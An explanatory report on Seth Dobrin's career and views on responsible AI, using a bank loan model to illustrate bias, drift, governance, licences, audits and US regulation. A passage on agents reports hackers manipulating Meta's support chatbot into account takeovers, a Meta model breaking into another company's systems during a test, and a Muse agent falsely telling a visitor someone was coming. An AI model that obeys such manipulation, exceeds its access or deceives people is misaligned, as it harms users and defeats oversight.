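# Seth Dobrin's views on responsible AI in companies

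## Who Seth Dobrin is and what responsible AI means in a company

Seth Dobrin trained as a geneticist, became a data executive and was later IBM's first global chief AI officer. As of 2026, he runs ARYA Labs, a company that sells an alternative to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since about 2021 he has publicly argued for responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it is fair, explainable, secure and accountable to the people it affects. He speaks mostly to people who run or fund companies. A bank or an insurer often buys its AI from another company, adapts it, and lets it advise or decide on matters that can change a customer's life. Dobrin discusses what such a firm owes that customer and how it should organise itself to meet that obligation.

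### From genetics to IBM

Dobrin earned his doctorate at Arizona State University, in molecular and statistical genetics according to the Responsible AI Institute (2022). According to The Org's *Seth Dobrin, Ph.D*, his dissertation was on the genetics of neuropsychiatric disorders, and he did early work on sudden infant death syndrome using chips that read many genetic variants at once. His scientific papers from those years are in genetics. His authority when he writes about AI comes more from his experience running large data teams than from experiments.

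By September 2016 Dobrin was director of digital strategies at Monsanto, the seed and herbicide company. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *How to position the CDO role to best use data* (2016), he described his work as helping the company through a cultural shift and finding new revenue. Monsanto already collected geospatial data for farming, and he wanted other parts of the company to use it. He gave the interview at an IBM event for chief data officers, two months before he joined IBM.

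Seth Dobrin joined IBM in November 2016 as vice president and chief data officer of IBM Analytics, according to QCRI's *Seth Dobrin, PhD* (2018), and late in 2017 he set up a team of data scientists called Data Science Elite. He became global chief AI officer in February 2021, according to Corinium Intelligence's *Top 100 Data Innovator 2022*, and left in 2022. Short biographies sometimes merge these posts, so that he seems to have joined in 2016 as chief AI officer. In 2022 the Responsible AI Institute claimed that he was IBM's first chief AI officer, but BLLA's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, a speaker's biography for a 2026 hotel investment conference, calls him "the world's first CAIO".

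IBM was selling business AI under the Watson brand, along with consulting and cloud software. ITWeb's *Seth Dobrin* describes Dobrin's task as "making Watson the AI for Business". He told Corinium Intelligence that the plan rested on understanding the language of business, automating work, and trust, which made trust part of the product. In talks such as SEMI's *Trustworthy AI*, he told executives that ethics and governance had replaced technology as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. IBM had software and consultants to address that problem.

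### Certification, advice, a fund and a product

Dobrin joined the advisory board of the Responsible AI Institute in April 2021, two months into the chief AI job, according to AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook*. The institute is a non-profit that assesses and certifies companies' AI. It named him president and a board member on 9 November 2022 to speed up adoption of its certification.

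By then he also had his own business. Qantm AI (2022) announced its launch in Dubai on 8 September as a strategic advisory firm that would show clients "measurable value every six weeks". A day later, Qantm AI's *Seth Dobrin, Ph.D., Departs From IBM* (2022) also described the firm as a software and infrastructure reseller, and in October Qantm AI (2022) announced partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM. The firm called itself independent and vendor-agnostic. An adviser who resells several vendors' products may well be neutral between them, but he still has a reason to recommend that the client buy something.

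For a time Dobrin held a third post, as chief executive of Trustwise; Creativity4Better's *Dr. Seth Dobrin* lists all three together. Trustwise sells software that checks the output of generative AI for invented facts, leaked data and breaches of company policy, and that lowers running costs. Its founder, Manoj Saxena, had also founded the Responsible AI Institute, according to theCUBE Research's *Trustwise's Optimize:ai Launches, All Eyes on Gen AI Safety and Efficiency*. Dobrin was therefore president of a non-profit that assessed companies' AI while running a business that sold companies tools for controlling it. By March 2025 Saxena was chief executive of Trustwise, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

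Dobrin's next venture was a fund for safe and ethical AI, which 1infinity Ventures (2024) announced in May 2024 with Silicon Sands, a venture studio (a firm that helps to create start-ups as well as finance them). Dobrin was a general partner of the fund and the founder of the studio, according to Odds on Open's *How Silicon Sands' Seth Dobrin Is Investing in a Future* (2025). The partners offered investors both high returns and high ethical standards. In June 2024, 1infinity Ventures (2024) said that it planned to raise $500 million and expected to close the round soon. Nine months later, in Qantm AI's *Dr. Seth Dobrin Launches First-Ever Global AI Venture Fund* (2025), Dobrin announced the launch of the same fund again. None of these announcements shows how much the partners raised.

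Dobrin founded ARYA Labs in July 2025 with Lukasz Chmiel, its chief technology officer. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Its product is based on a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. ARYA describes the model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The company sells to aerospace and defence, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, and energy. ARYA Labs' *An A.I. Architecture Worth Billions Has a Mathematical Ceiling, New Proofs Show* (2026) advertises a design platform for engineers who work on jet engines, spacecraft or medical devices, and offers commercial licences. The biography at BLLA claims that probabilistic AI is "illegal" in the sectors ARYA serves, but this is sales language and not a reliable description of the law.

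At each stage since 2021, then, Dobrin recommended a remedy that his organisation was offering. It is harder to say whether the belief or the business came first. While still at IBM, he told Corinium Intelligence that he had been working on his framework for human-centred AI for about a decade, and ITWeb already lists neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, among his interests. Both interests are older than the companies he later built on them. Still, since July 2025 he has had a product that benefits whenever rival kinds of AI look unsafe, and readers can easily miss this connection. IAPP's *Seth Dobrin* presents him only as the founder and chief executive of Qantm AI, the advisory firm. He still holds that post, but EnterpriseDB's *World Models and the AI-Ready Organization* gives both his titles, and the second is the relevant one for his recent writing.

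### The basic terms, at a bank that lends money

A bank might use a model to decide on personal loans. (The Responsible AI Institute worked on a pilot on automated lending in Canada, which Dobrin told AI Business in December 2022 was finishing.) The bank gives the model its records of past loans, with each borrower's income, debts, employment and repayments. The model learns from these which combinations went with default, then gives each new applicant a probability of defaulting. The bank picks a cut-off, say 5 per cent, and lends to applicants below it.

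Bias here means that the model systematically disadvantages one group of applicants, whether or not anyone intends it. If loan officers spent years refusing people from certain districts, the bank has few records of those people repaying, and the model cannot learn that they do. Deleting ethnic origin from the data does not fix this, because an address or an employer can reveal much of the same information. The bank must also decide what to measure, because different policies can each be called fair. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 80 of every 100 in another. A single cut-off for everyone will usually approve a smaller share of the second group, while approving equal shares will usually require two different cut-offs.

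Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gave a particular answer. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the model, and a regulator may want to know whether the model's reasons were lawful. Anyone can read the reasons off the score sheet of a simple points system, but the bank has to use a second method to estimate a large neural network's reasons, and the estimate may be wrong. At IBM, Dobrin advised settling early who will use a system, whom it will affect and what problem it solves. A team can then work out which biases to look for and which explanations it must give. He calls this starting point human-centred AI.

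Model drift is the decline in a model's accuracy or fairness as the data it receives in use diverges from the data it was trained on. Suppose the bank built its model when interest rates were low and employment was steady. Interest rates then rise, and of the applicants the model gives a 3 per cent chance of default, 6 per cent now default. The software reports no fault because nothing in it has changed. The bank can detect the problem only by comparing predictions with actual repayments, and missed payments take months to appear. In DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*, Dobrin calls for "observability", meaning monitoring models in use, in real time, and acting on the findings.

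Many firms now also depend on foundation models, which are large models that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt. Our bank might use one to read payslips or summarise applicants' letters. Before ChatGPT existed, Dobrin told Corinium Intelligence that once a base model has learned from a very large body of data, a company needs far less data of its own to adapt it. But the bank is still responsible to its customers for the system, even though it may never have seen the data used to train the base model.

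AI governance is the set of rules, roles, controls and records through which an organisation decides which AI to use and how. At the bank, someone has the authority to approve the loan model and someone else has the authority to switch it off. Staff compare approval rates between groups on a fixed schedule, keep a log of each version, and hear appeals. Responsible AI is the wider practice that these arrangements serve. RTInsights' *6Q4* (2022), an interview with Dobrin, opens by defining it as AI that does no harm to "human health, wealth, or livelihood". A lender could never meet that definition literally, because refusing a loan can deprive an applicant of a livelihood, and so can granting one that the applicant cannot repay. The bank therefore needs a standard for which harms it may risk and what it must do about them.

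Dobrin usually refers to the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in 2019 and amended them in 2024. EDRM's *The Future of AI Is Here* (2024) describes the amendments as slight. The OECD (2024) calls the principles the first inter-governmental standard on AI, and they formed the basis of the AI principles that G20 leaders endorsed in June 2019. Five of the ten principles are recommendations to governments. The other five describe trustworthy AI and apply to the bank roughly as follows.

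| OECD principle | What it asks of the loan model |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | The model helps more people to get credit they can afford, besides earning money for the bank. |
| Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | The bank looks for unjustified gaps between groups and protects applicants' data. |
| Transparency and explainability | Applicants know that a model took part, and can learn the main reasons for a refusal. |
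| Robustness, security and safety | The model copes when the economy turns, and outsiders cannot tamper with it. |
| Accountability | Identifiable people at the bank answer for what the model does. |

The principles are not legally binding and contain no numbers. A bank that adopts all five still has to decide how wide a gap in approval rates it will tolerate, and whether an estimated explanation is good enough for someone denied a mortgage. The principles work best as a list of questions a firm must answer.

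### What Dobrin has published

Dobrin has argued for responsible AI in interviews, conference talks, podcasts, a book and a newsletter. The book, *AI iQ for a Human-Focused Future*, came out in July 2024, though the publisher gives its copyright year as 2025. It is a manual for executives, and its main advice is to start with business strategy and then choose technology to fit it. Six of its thirteen chapters cover kinds of "readiness", including data, infrastructure and compliance, and one covers the role of chief AI officer, which Dobrin had held.

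Dobrin's newsletter, *Silicon Sands News*, is written for founders, executives and investors and has over 29,000 subscribers. Through the autumn of 2024, he opened its issues with a statement on responsible investment and the OECD AI Principles, published in the name of his studio and his fund. One issue from that September, *The List* (2024), offered 41 product ideas drawn from the EU AI Act. This is typical of his approach, which treats new legal duties as business opportunities too. By 2026 he was writing about a market in which he competes. One *TECH-EXTRA* issue of the newsletter lists ARYA Labs with World Labs, AMI Labs and Nvidia among the bets open to investors. In another, titled "Right Once Drift Wrong", he warns investors that world models soon stop resembling the world. ARYA Labs used the same phrase against its competitors in its June 2026 press release.

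Two 2026 technical papers from ARYA Labs are the closest thing in this record to AI research. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe their own company's system in *ARYA*, which they call a white paper. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) is more mathematical and includes proofs that a computer can check line by line. Nearly everything else is advice drawn from long experience inside large companies. It seldom compares firms that followed the advice with firms that did not, so most of the evidence for or against it has to come from other people's work.

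Dobrin believes a company should govern its own AI, starting from the business problem and the people the system will affect. He also wants outside pressure from auditors who check companies against published standards, investors who ask about safety before investing, and laws that make some of this compulsory. Since founding ARYA Labs, he has argued that engineers can build safety into the design of an AI system so that the system cannot switch it off.

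## How a company should govern its own AI

### Starting from the business and the people affected

Dobrin's method begins before a company has any AI to govern. In "Gen AI Hype or Hindenburg", a newsletter issue from August 2024, he argued that companies' most common mistake is to ask what a new technology can do instead of what the business needs. He would start with the revenue and profit that executives have promised shareholders and work out which results would deliver them. The company then looks through its processes for high costs, inconsistent work and frustrated customers, and asks whether AI would help, since sometimes it won't.

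For each promising use of AI, Dobrin lists seven things to examine: the available data, the accuracy the job requires, whether people can understand the model and diagnose its errors, security and legal compliance, the effect on customers, staff and suppliers, the computing equipment, and the skills to maintain the model. Loan approval is his example of a job where people must be able to understand the model.

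Giving an AI project a stated purpose helps governance as well as budgets, because people can tell when the project has failed. A bank that buys a loan model just to "use AI" has no way to judge it, but if the bank's goal is to cut its decision time from five days to one without more defaults, it can check both numbers and switch the model off if the results are poor.

Dobrin's human-centred approach to AI at IBM put people first. He told Corinium Intelligence that a team had to ask how its system would make someone's life "better, cheaper or faster". IBM built the approach into a design method that started with people, then moved to business strategy, AI strategy and the daily work of data teams. In the 2024 newsletter's list of seven, shareholders come first and the effect on customers comes fifth.

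Starting from profit and starting from the borrower usually lead to the same decision, since a lender that turns away good borrowers loses money too. They lead to different decisions when harm is profitable. Suppose a bank earns more in late fees from struggling borrowers than it loses when some of them default. That gives an executive who starts from profit a reason to pursue the AI project, and one who starts from the borrower a reason to drop it. In the newsletter, Dobrin tells companies to avoid inequitable outcomes but doesn't say how much profit they should give up to do so.

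Dobrin's book covers value, culture and organisational structure in chapters 3 to 5, before infrastructure and data. It covers compliance in chapter 10. Dobrin also wants AI teams to be diverse. This could help a bank, because someone who grew up in a district that lenders avoid may notice sooner that postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnic origin.

### Authority, an inventory and monitoring

In an October 2024 interview for the blog of SAP LeanIX, which sells software for cataloguing a company's IT systems, Dobrin said that the board and top executives must mandate AI governance so that it has "teeth" and "full decision rights" (Reich Pogladic, 2024, *AI Governance Interview*). At a bank, this would let the head of AI governance delay a model or switch it off over the objections of the head of lending. Without that power, the head of AI governance could report a problem, but people whose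 bonuses may depend on loan volume would decide what to do about it.

The company then needs a list of the AI it uses. Dobrin includes shadow AI, which employees use without the company's knowledge or approval, and he recommends automated tools to find it. Such tools can search cloud accounts for running models, code for AI libraries and network logs for traffic to AI services. He also wants the tools to map the data each model processes, so the company can see where personal information goes and comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

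Next, the company scores each model's risks and monitors it in use for bias, security weaknesses, changes in the incoming data and model drift. Staff from IT, data science, compliance and the business units share the work and carry out regular manual audits as well as automated ones. Dobrin expected software to take over more of this as countries adopted conflicting rules.

Dobrin was running an advisory firm at the time and LeanIX sold cataloguing software, so both stood to gain if companies took the advice. The advice is sensible but general. He does not say which risk score counts as high or how wide a gap between groups should trigger an alert, and a bank has to decide both before it can start monitoring.

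### A loan model before and after launch

Suppose a bank tests its loan model on 10,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B. It approves 6,000 from group A (60 per cent) and 5,100 from group B (51 per cent), so the ratio of the two rates is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. The rule is not a legal test for lending, but the bank can use 0.80 as a threshold to monitor. The bank launches the model because its ratio is above that threshold.

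Over the next year, interest rates rise. Applicants now spend more of their income on debt payments, and the model learned from past loans that people who do so default more often. Group B has more variable-rate debt, so its members' payments rise further. Of the next 10,000 applicants from each group, the bank approves 5,800 from group A and 4,300 from group B. The ratio is now 0.43 ÷ 0.58 = 0.74, although nobody has changed the model. The bank's overall approval rate has fallen from 55.5 to 50.5 per cent, which the lending team could easily mistake for ordinary caution in a worse economy.

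Each step of Dobrin's method contributes something different here:

| Step | What it does at the bank |
|---|---|
| Starting from the people affected | The bank decides before launch to compare approval rates between groups. |
| Board mandate | The head of governance can suspend the model even if the head of lending objects. |
| Inventory, including shadow AI | The bank finds that two branches still run an older copy, and that some loan officers paste applications into a public chatbot. |
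| Data tracing | Analysts link the fall to one input, the share of income that goes on debt. |
| Risk scoring | The loan model gets a monthly check, while the model that sorts the post gets a yearly one. |
| Monitoring | The bank sees the ratio fall from 0.85 to 0.74. |

Dobrin's method gives someone the authority to decide how the bank responds to the alarm, but it doesn't include a rule for making that decision. If group A's approvals stayed at 5,800, the bank would need to approve 4,640 applicants from group B, 340 more than it does now, to return the ratio to 0.80. It could find a better measure of debt, or relax the cut-off for everyone and accept more defaults. It could also keep the model and argue that applicants from group B have become riskier. That may be true, since the ratio measures the size of the gap but not whether it is justified.

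Real-time monitoring, which he recommends, is also unreliable for small samples. Suppose a branch sees only 100 applicants from each group, and the true approval rates are still 60 and 51 per cent. By chance alone, its ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in three. If this sets off an alarm each time, staff will soon learn to ignore it.

The bank can't tell from any of these steps whether it was right to refuse people. It refused 5,700 applicants from group B in the second year and will never know whether they would have repaid. If the model overestimates their risk, the error won't appear in the repayment data. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults. The records also leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

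### What a company cannot check in a model it buys

Suppose the bank adds a foundation model to read applicants' payslips. It can trace its own data into the model, but not the data the supplier used for training. Dobrin told Reich Pogladic that this makes it harder for companies to ensure they comply with the GDPR or the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. For example, anyone who accepts a licence can download Meta's language model *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta's page for the model describes the training data as about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from "publicly available sources". A bank can have a complete copy of the model and still not know whether its customers' personal details were in that text.

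While Dobrin was at IBM, the company held that the supplier should choose the training data carefully. TNW's *IBM's human-centered approach is the only big tech blueprint* (2022), an admiring opinion piece about a talk he gave that June, describes IBM picking datasets from various sources and applying its own terms to them before training. In the same talk, Dobrin called GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, two early OpenAI models, "toys". That judgement now looks wrong, but a bank still has to worry about the faults that prompted it, such as models producing nonsense and leaking private information.

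Careful selection by the supplier helps, but the buyer has to trust that it was done. The bank can, however, test the model's output. It could submit the same payslip under different names, in different layouts and languages, and count the errors. This would show whether the model misreads some people's payslips more often, even if the bank never learned why.

A downloaded model also comes with a licence. In September 2024, in an issue on "faux-pen source" models, Dobrin warned founders and investors about the licence for Llama 3. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had presented Llama as open source. Dobrin welcomed the free access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but argued that the licence was too restrictive to count as open source. He objected mainly to a threshold of 700 million monthly users, a limit on using the model's outputs, and a clause about lawsuits.

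Dobrin thought the threshold would hurt companies that grow. Once a product built on Llama passed 700 million monthly users, he believed, its maker would need a separate agreement with Meta and would depend on the model too much to bargain. But the threshold in the licence applies on the day Meta releases a version, and it covers users of all products from the company and its affiliates. On that wording, a start-up that reaches 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it already has, and would need Meta's permission only for versions released after that.

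Dobrin thought the limit on outputs mattered even more. Users of Llama 3 could not use its output to improve any other large language model, and he knew of several start-ups that were doing so to build their systems. Meta had dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 on 23 July, eight weeks before his article. Mitchell (2024) pointed this out the next day in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Since then, companies have been able to train other models on Llama's output, provided that the name of any such model they distribute starts with "Llama". Dobrin described the older licence correctly, but his readers could have avoided the problem by using the newer version.

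The old rule was also harder to interpret than it looked. The licence mentions only other large language models, while Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* extends the restriction to any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". A bank that used Llama 3 to label customers' letters and then trained a small sorting program on the labels would have complied with the wording of the licence but broken the rule as Meta explains it.

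The lawsuit clause ends a company's licence to use Llama if the company claims in court that Llama or its outputs infringe its intellectual property. Dobrin acknowledged that software licences often include a similar clause for patents, but he feared that this one would deter companies from defending their inventions. The clause covers copyright as well as patents, and it applies to suits against anyone, although his summary mentions only claims against Meta. If a rival's Llama chatbot reproduced our bank's copyrighted manuals, the bank would lose its own right to use Llama if it sued.

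Other terms may matter more to a lender. Meta forbids using Llama 3.1 to facilitate discrimination in credit, and can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. A bank with a biased loan system could therefore lose the right to use the model, as well as get into trouble with regulators. According to Meta, companies based in the EU also have restricted rights to the later Llama models that handle images, so a French bank might not be able to use one to read scanned payslips.

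By 2026 some leading developers had loosened their licence terms and others had tightened them. In August, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that companies can run on their own machines, under Apache 2.0. This is a standard open-source licence with no threshold for users or revenue. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, tightened its terms for Kimi K3, a much larger model. The licence for K3's predecessor had only required very successful products to display the model's name, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. For K3, Moonshot added a separate agreement for companies that sell access to the model, once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. This threshold does apply to later growth, so these companies face the trap that Dobrin thought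 he saw in Llama.

Our bank would face a different condition under Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. If it ran K3 in a loan app that brought in more than $20 million a month, it would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently to borrowers, unless it used the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Internal use is exempt, but only if the model's output reaches no one outside the company. Dobrin was therefore right that companies should read the licence before they depend on a model. Terms change between versions, so the inventory also has to record which version each team is using.

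### Results, and the difficulty with agents

Dobrin offers few measurements to support this advice. His publisher promotes the book as giving "practical, real-world advice" instead of case studies. Reich Pogladic credits Dobrin's data and AI work at Monsanto with billions of dollars in new revenue and savings but gives no breakdown, and the figure does not measure harm to the people affected.

Counting incidents could be a misleading way to compare companies that govern AI as Dobrin recommends with companies that don't. A bank that monitors its loan model records the fall to 0.74 as an incident, while a bank that doesn't monitor records nothing and appears safer. It would be fairer to have the same outside auditors look for the same faults in both kinds of company. Dobrin's steps are plausible because each one can expose a particular failure, as in the loan example, but he doesn't estimate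 how many harmful decisions they prevent.

His inventory also needs to change for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. In June 2026 Willison described, in *46 posts tagged “meta”*, how hackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address to the accounts. An inventory of models could easily list such a chatbot as a low-risk customer service tool, but it was dangerous because it had permission to complete an account recovery. A company therefore has to record what each agent can do and update the entry whenever someone connects the agent to another tool. The entry may still be wrong. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test because an outside contractor had given it internet access by mistake.

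Agents that employees bring to work are even harder to find. Meta's Muse agent, a consumer product, gives each user a virtual computer in Meta's cloud. If a loan officer connected it to her work email, the bank could search all its servers and find no model. Willison also quotes a message in which one user's Muse agent admits it told a man waiting outside the user's building "Yep I'm here!" when nobody was coming down to meet him. At a bank, an agent with the same fault could wrongly tell an applicant that a loan had gone through, and the bank might first hear about it from the applicant.

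## What auditors, investors and the law should require

Even if a bank follows all of Dobrin's advice on internal governance, a refused loan applicant can't verify that, because the applicant can't see the bank's AI inventory, its monthly checks or the record of who approved the model. Dobrin therefore wants outsiders to check companies' AI, and he began with auditors.

### Certification for companies that weren't ready

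When Dobrin became president of the Responsible AI Institute in November 2022, its staff had already written conformity assessments, which are structured checks of whether an organisation or an individual AI system meets a stated standard. An auditor would work through the assessment, and a company that passed would receive a certificate. When he was appointed, Dobrin said he wanted these certificates to become the "de facto standard".

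In Analytics Insight's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, he named six things to measure in an AI system: explainability, bias, day-to-day operation, robustness and security, consumer protection, and accountability. For our bank's loan model, an assessor might ask for approval rates by group and a copy of the appeals procedure. An assessor of the whole bank would ask who can suspend a model. The bank could answer that well even if its loan model rejected reliable borrowers from one district.

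In December 2022 Dobrin told AI Business that few organisations were ready for an audit. A bank that was not ready might have no log of model versions, or never have compared approval rates between groups, so an auditor would have almost nothing to examine. The institute therefore let companies run the same assessments on themselves, or bring in a "second party" to check their work.

Dobrin compared this with SOC 2, an audit that software companies use to show customers that they protect data. The comparison only partly fits, because independent accountants carry out SOC 2 audits, while a second party is usually closer to the company, such as a customer or an adviser. In the more demanding version of SOC 2, the accountants also test whether a company's controls worked over several months. Dobrin's arrangement is more like the readiness check that many software companies go through before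 the audit. SOC 2 is a better precedent for how certification could spread, because many large customers won't buy from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, even though no general law requires one.

The institute was also building add-ons for particular uses, which Dobrin called "cartridges". A cartridge for lending might cover the ratio of approval rates between groups, while one for hiring might cover how the software treats gaps in a CV. Hiring was the use that interested companies most, according to Analytics Insight, and start-ups that sold AI wanted an assessment to help them stand out.

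Dobrin said that in the pilot following the Canadian one on automated lending, an outside auditor would do an audit using the institute's assessment. He gave no results from the Canadian pilot. A convincing result would show that two auditors reached the same verdict on the same loan model and that the lender fixed the problems they found. The institute has continued to assess companies, and by autumn 2026 it had awarded the chip maker AMD a badge for "Organizational AI Governance". This badge is weak evidence about any particular AI system that AMD uses or sells.

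### Self-assessment or an independent audit

The bank's loan model had an approval ratio of 0.85 at launch and 0.74 a year later. If the bank assessed itself, it could truthfully report the launch figure and leave out the later one, and its staff know which answer their managers would prefer. An independent auditor would ask for recent decisions and find 0.74.

The institute's independence is open to question too. Its founders in 2017 included the financial services company USAA, the health insurer Anthem and the AI software company CognitiveScale. Amazon's cloud business and the consultancy BCG joined as members in 2022, and part of Dobrin's job was to recruit more companies, including software vendors. An institute that needs members has a reason not to fail them in assessments, though this doesn't show that it ever assessed anyone leniently. Accountants also depend on the companies they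 audit, but they can lose their licences over a careless audit, whereas AI assessors had no comparable licence.

Companies could use self-assessment to prepare for an audit, as long as they didn't advertise the result as certification. The best argument for starting there is that an unprepared company learns little from a failed audit. If the bank keeps no records, the auditor will only tell it what it already knows. A self-assessment is cheaper and shows staff which records to start keeping, but it mainly helps the bank. Applicants and regulators would benefit more from the failed audit, because they would learn that the bank was deciding loans without records.

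Companies may accept outside checks to protect their reputations. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard under which companies can have their AI management certified. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 57 per cent of Americans said businesses could ease concerns about AI by being transparent about how they use it. But reputation puts little pressure on a lender whose customers don't know that a model refused them. Dobrin has said the law is also needed in such cases.

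### Dobrin's views on regulation from 2022 to 2025

In the December 2022 interview with AI Business, Dobrin welcomed the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, a set of principles with no legal force, as a response to public demand for protection. He praised several large companies for their interest and said that "regulation is going to be required for this space", but didn't say what the regulation should contain. Elsewhere he said that AI needs extra care when it affects someone's health, wealth or livelihood, which would suggest stricter rules for a loan model than for a film recommender.

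In the subtitle of his September 2024 newsletter issue "Crash Testing, Seatbelts & Speed Limits", Dobrin held both developers and deployers of AI responsible for product safety. On that view, our bank couldn't put all the blame for a faulty payslip reader on the company that trained the model.

A month later, Dobrin gave Reich Pogladic a five-year forecast. He expected countries to adopt different and often conflicting rules, and governments to demand more transparency through audits and required explanations. Companies would then turn to software to meet their legal duties. He thought regulators would focus more on bias by race and gender than on moral differences between regions. Although he expected conflicting rules, he called in the same interview for a globally consistent standard based on the OECD AI Principles.

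The forecast of conflicting rules soon looked right. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the Biden administration's policies to remove what he called barriers to innovation, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The evidence for the forecast of more transparency is mixed. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, while the federal government moved towards lighter rules.

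Dobrin responded to both events in his newsletter. On 11 February 2025 he published an issue on Trump's executive orders, subtitled "The Need for a Streamlined National Framework" (listed in Dobrin and Rudd's *Responsible AI*, a page of the newsletter's archive). A week later he published an issue on Paris, subtitled "Investing In AI Safety At A Crossroads" (listed in Dobrin and Rudd's *AI Safety*). The first subtitle emphasizes simplicity more than his 2022 remark did. But a national framework is still regulation, so the wording is evidence of a new emphasis rather than a change of mind.

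Dobrin had business interests in both simple and complicated rules at the time. He was raising a fund for start-ups, which would benefit from simple rules. In March 2025 his advisory firm, Qantm AI, was also advertising a programme to prepare companies for Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to make sure staff understand the AI they use. Complicated rules create more demand for that kind of help.

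### One national standard or many state laws

The United States has been debating since 2025 how a national AI framework should affect state laws. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to achieve part of the ban's aim by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he opposed. According to Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes “Minimally Burdensome” Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

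Supporters of a single standard argue that a patchwork of state laws divides the American market. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) called the order justified until Congress acts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Executive Order Carries Benefits for Providers, Users* adds that keeping up with 50 sets of rules is especially expensive for start-ups. Suppose a start-up selling loan software spends $40,000 to understand and meet each state's rules. Ten states would cost it $400,000, enough to pay several employees, while a large bank could easily afford the same expense.

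That calculation assumes that all ten laws differ. If nine of the states copied the other's law, the start-up might spend little more than $40,000. Mintz expected other states to use California's SB 53 as a blueprint. The burden also depends on what a law requires. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that Trump complained at the signing about companies needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states". SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release.

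Defenders of state laws reply that Congress hasn't produced anything to replace them. According to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025 because federal legislators had left a gap. If the government blocks those measures before it passes a national law, people lose protection in the meantime. Members of both parties have opposed blocking them, as DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes.

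The two sides also disagree about what the rules should contain. In the order, Trump criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" because it might push companies to distort their models' output. Colorado's law covers differences in impact as well as in treatment, so our bank would have to take its fall from 0.85 to 0.74 seriously. Supporters see this as the law's purpose. Critics could reply that the model's output may accurately reflect a real difference in risk, and that a lender who adjusts the model will make worse predictions. Anyone writing a single national standard would have to settle this argument.

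The order may not have much effect on state laws. The law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted the administration could achieve by executive action what it had failed to get from Congress. Miller Johnson reported that some state lawmakers and legal commentators thought the administration lacked the constitutional authority. The firm expected little change for most businesses in the near term.

On 2 June 2026, Trump also signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the companies that build the most advanced models to share new ones with the government before release, according to a Hoover Institution commentary. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* warned that developers competing for customers might not want to wait for a 30-day review, and that the president might need a new law to compel them. The scheme doesn't cover a bank's loan model, so it does little for someone refused a loan.

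Dobrin's subtitle could fit either side of this dispute, because a national framework could set a minimum that states may add to, or it could replace state laws altogether. Replacing them would be simpler for start-ups, but it would meet the need for regulation that he described in 2022 only if the national law imposed real duties.

### What investors can enforce

Investors can set conditions without waiting for Congress. In May 2024 the partners of 1infinity Ventures, Dobrin's fund, argued that competition forces careful developers to either lose ground or compromise on safety. A fund that pays for careful work could make that choice easier. The partners planned to invest at early stages, when a start-up needs money badly and can still change its design cheaply. A founder might ignore a consultant's report on bias but would find it harder to ignore an investor who wanted the problem fixed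 before providing the money.

This pressure works only if the founder can't get the same money elsewhere on easier terms. An investor's resolve may also weaken after the investment, because the fund then shares in any profit the start-up makes from a harmful product. According to Odds on Open, Dobrin backs only start-ups that meet high ethical standards and deliver strong returns. Early investors usually wait years to learn whether returns will be strong. The rule, like his advice to companies, also leaves open how much profit to give up to avoid harm.

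In June 2024 the fund's partners hoped to raise $500 million, but 1infinity Ventures' *$150M+ One of a Kind Fund directly accepts crypto assets* (2025) described a fund of $150 million, with $125 million already committed. The partners' main selling point was now that investors could pay in cryptocurrency. They still promised to put each start-up through a three-stage evaluation in line with the OECD AI Principles, but they didn't explain the stages or what would make a start-up fail the evaluation.

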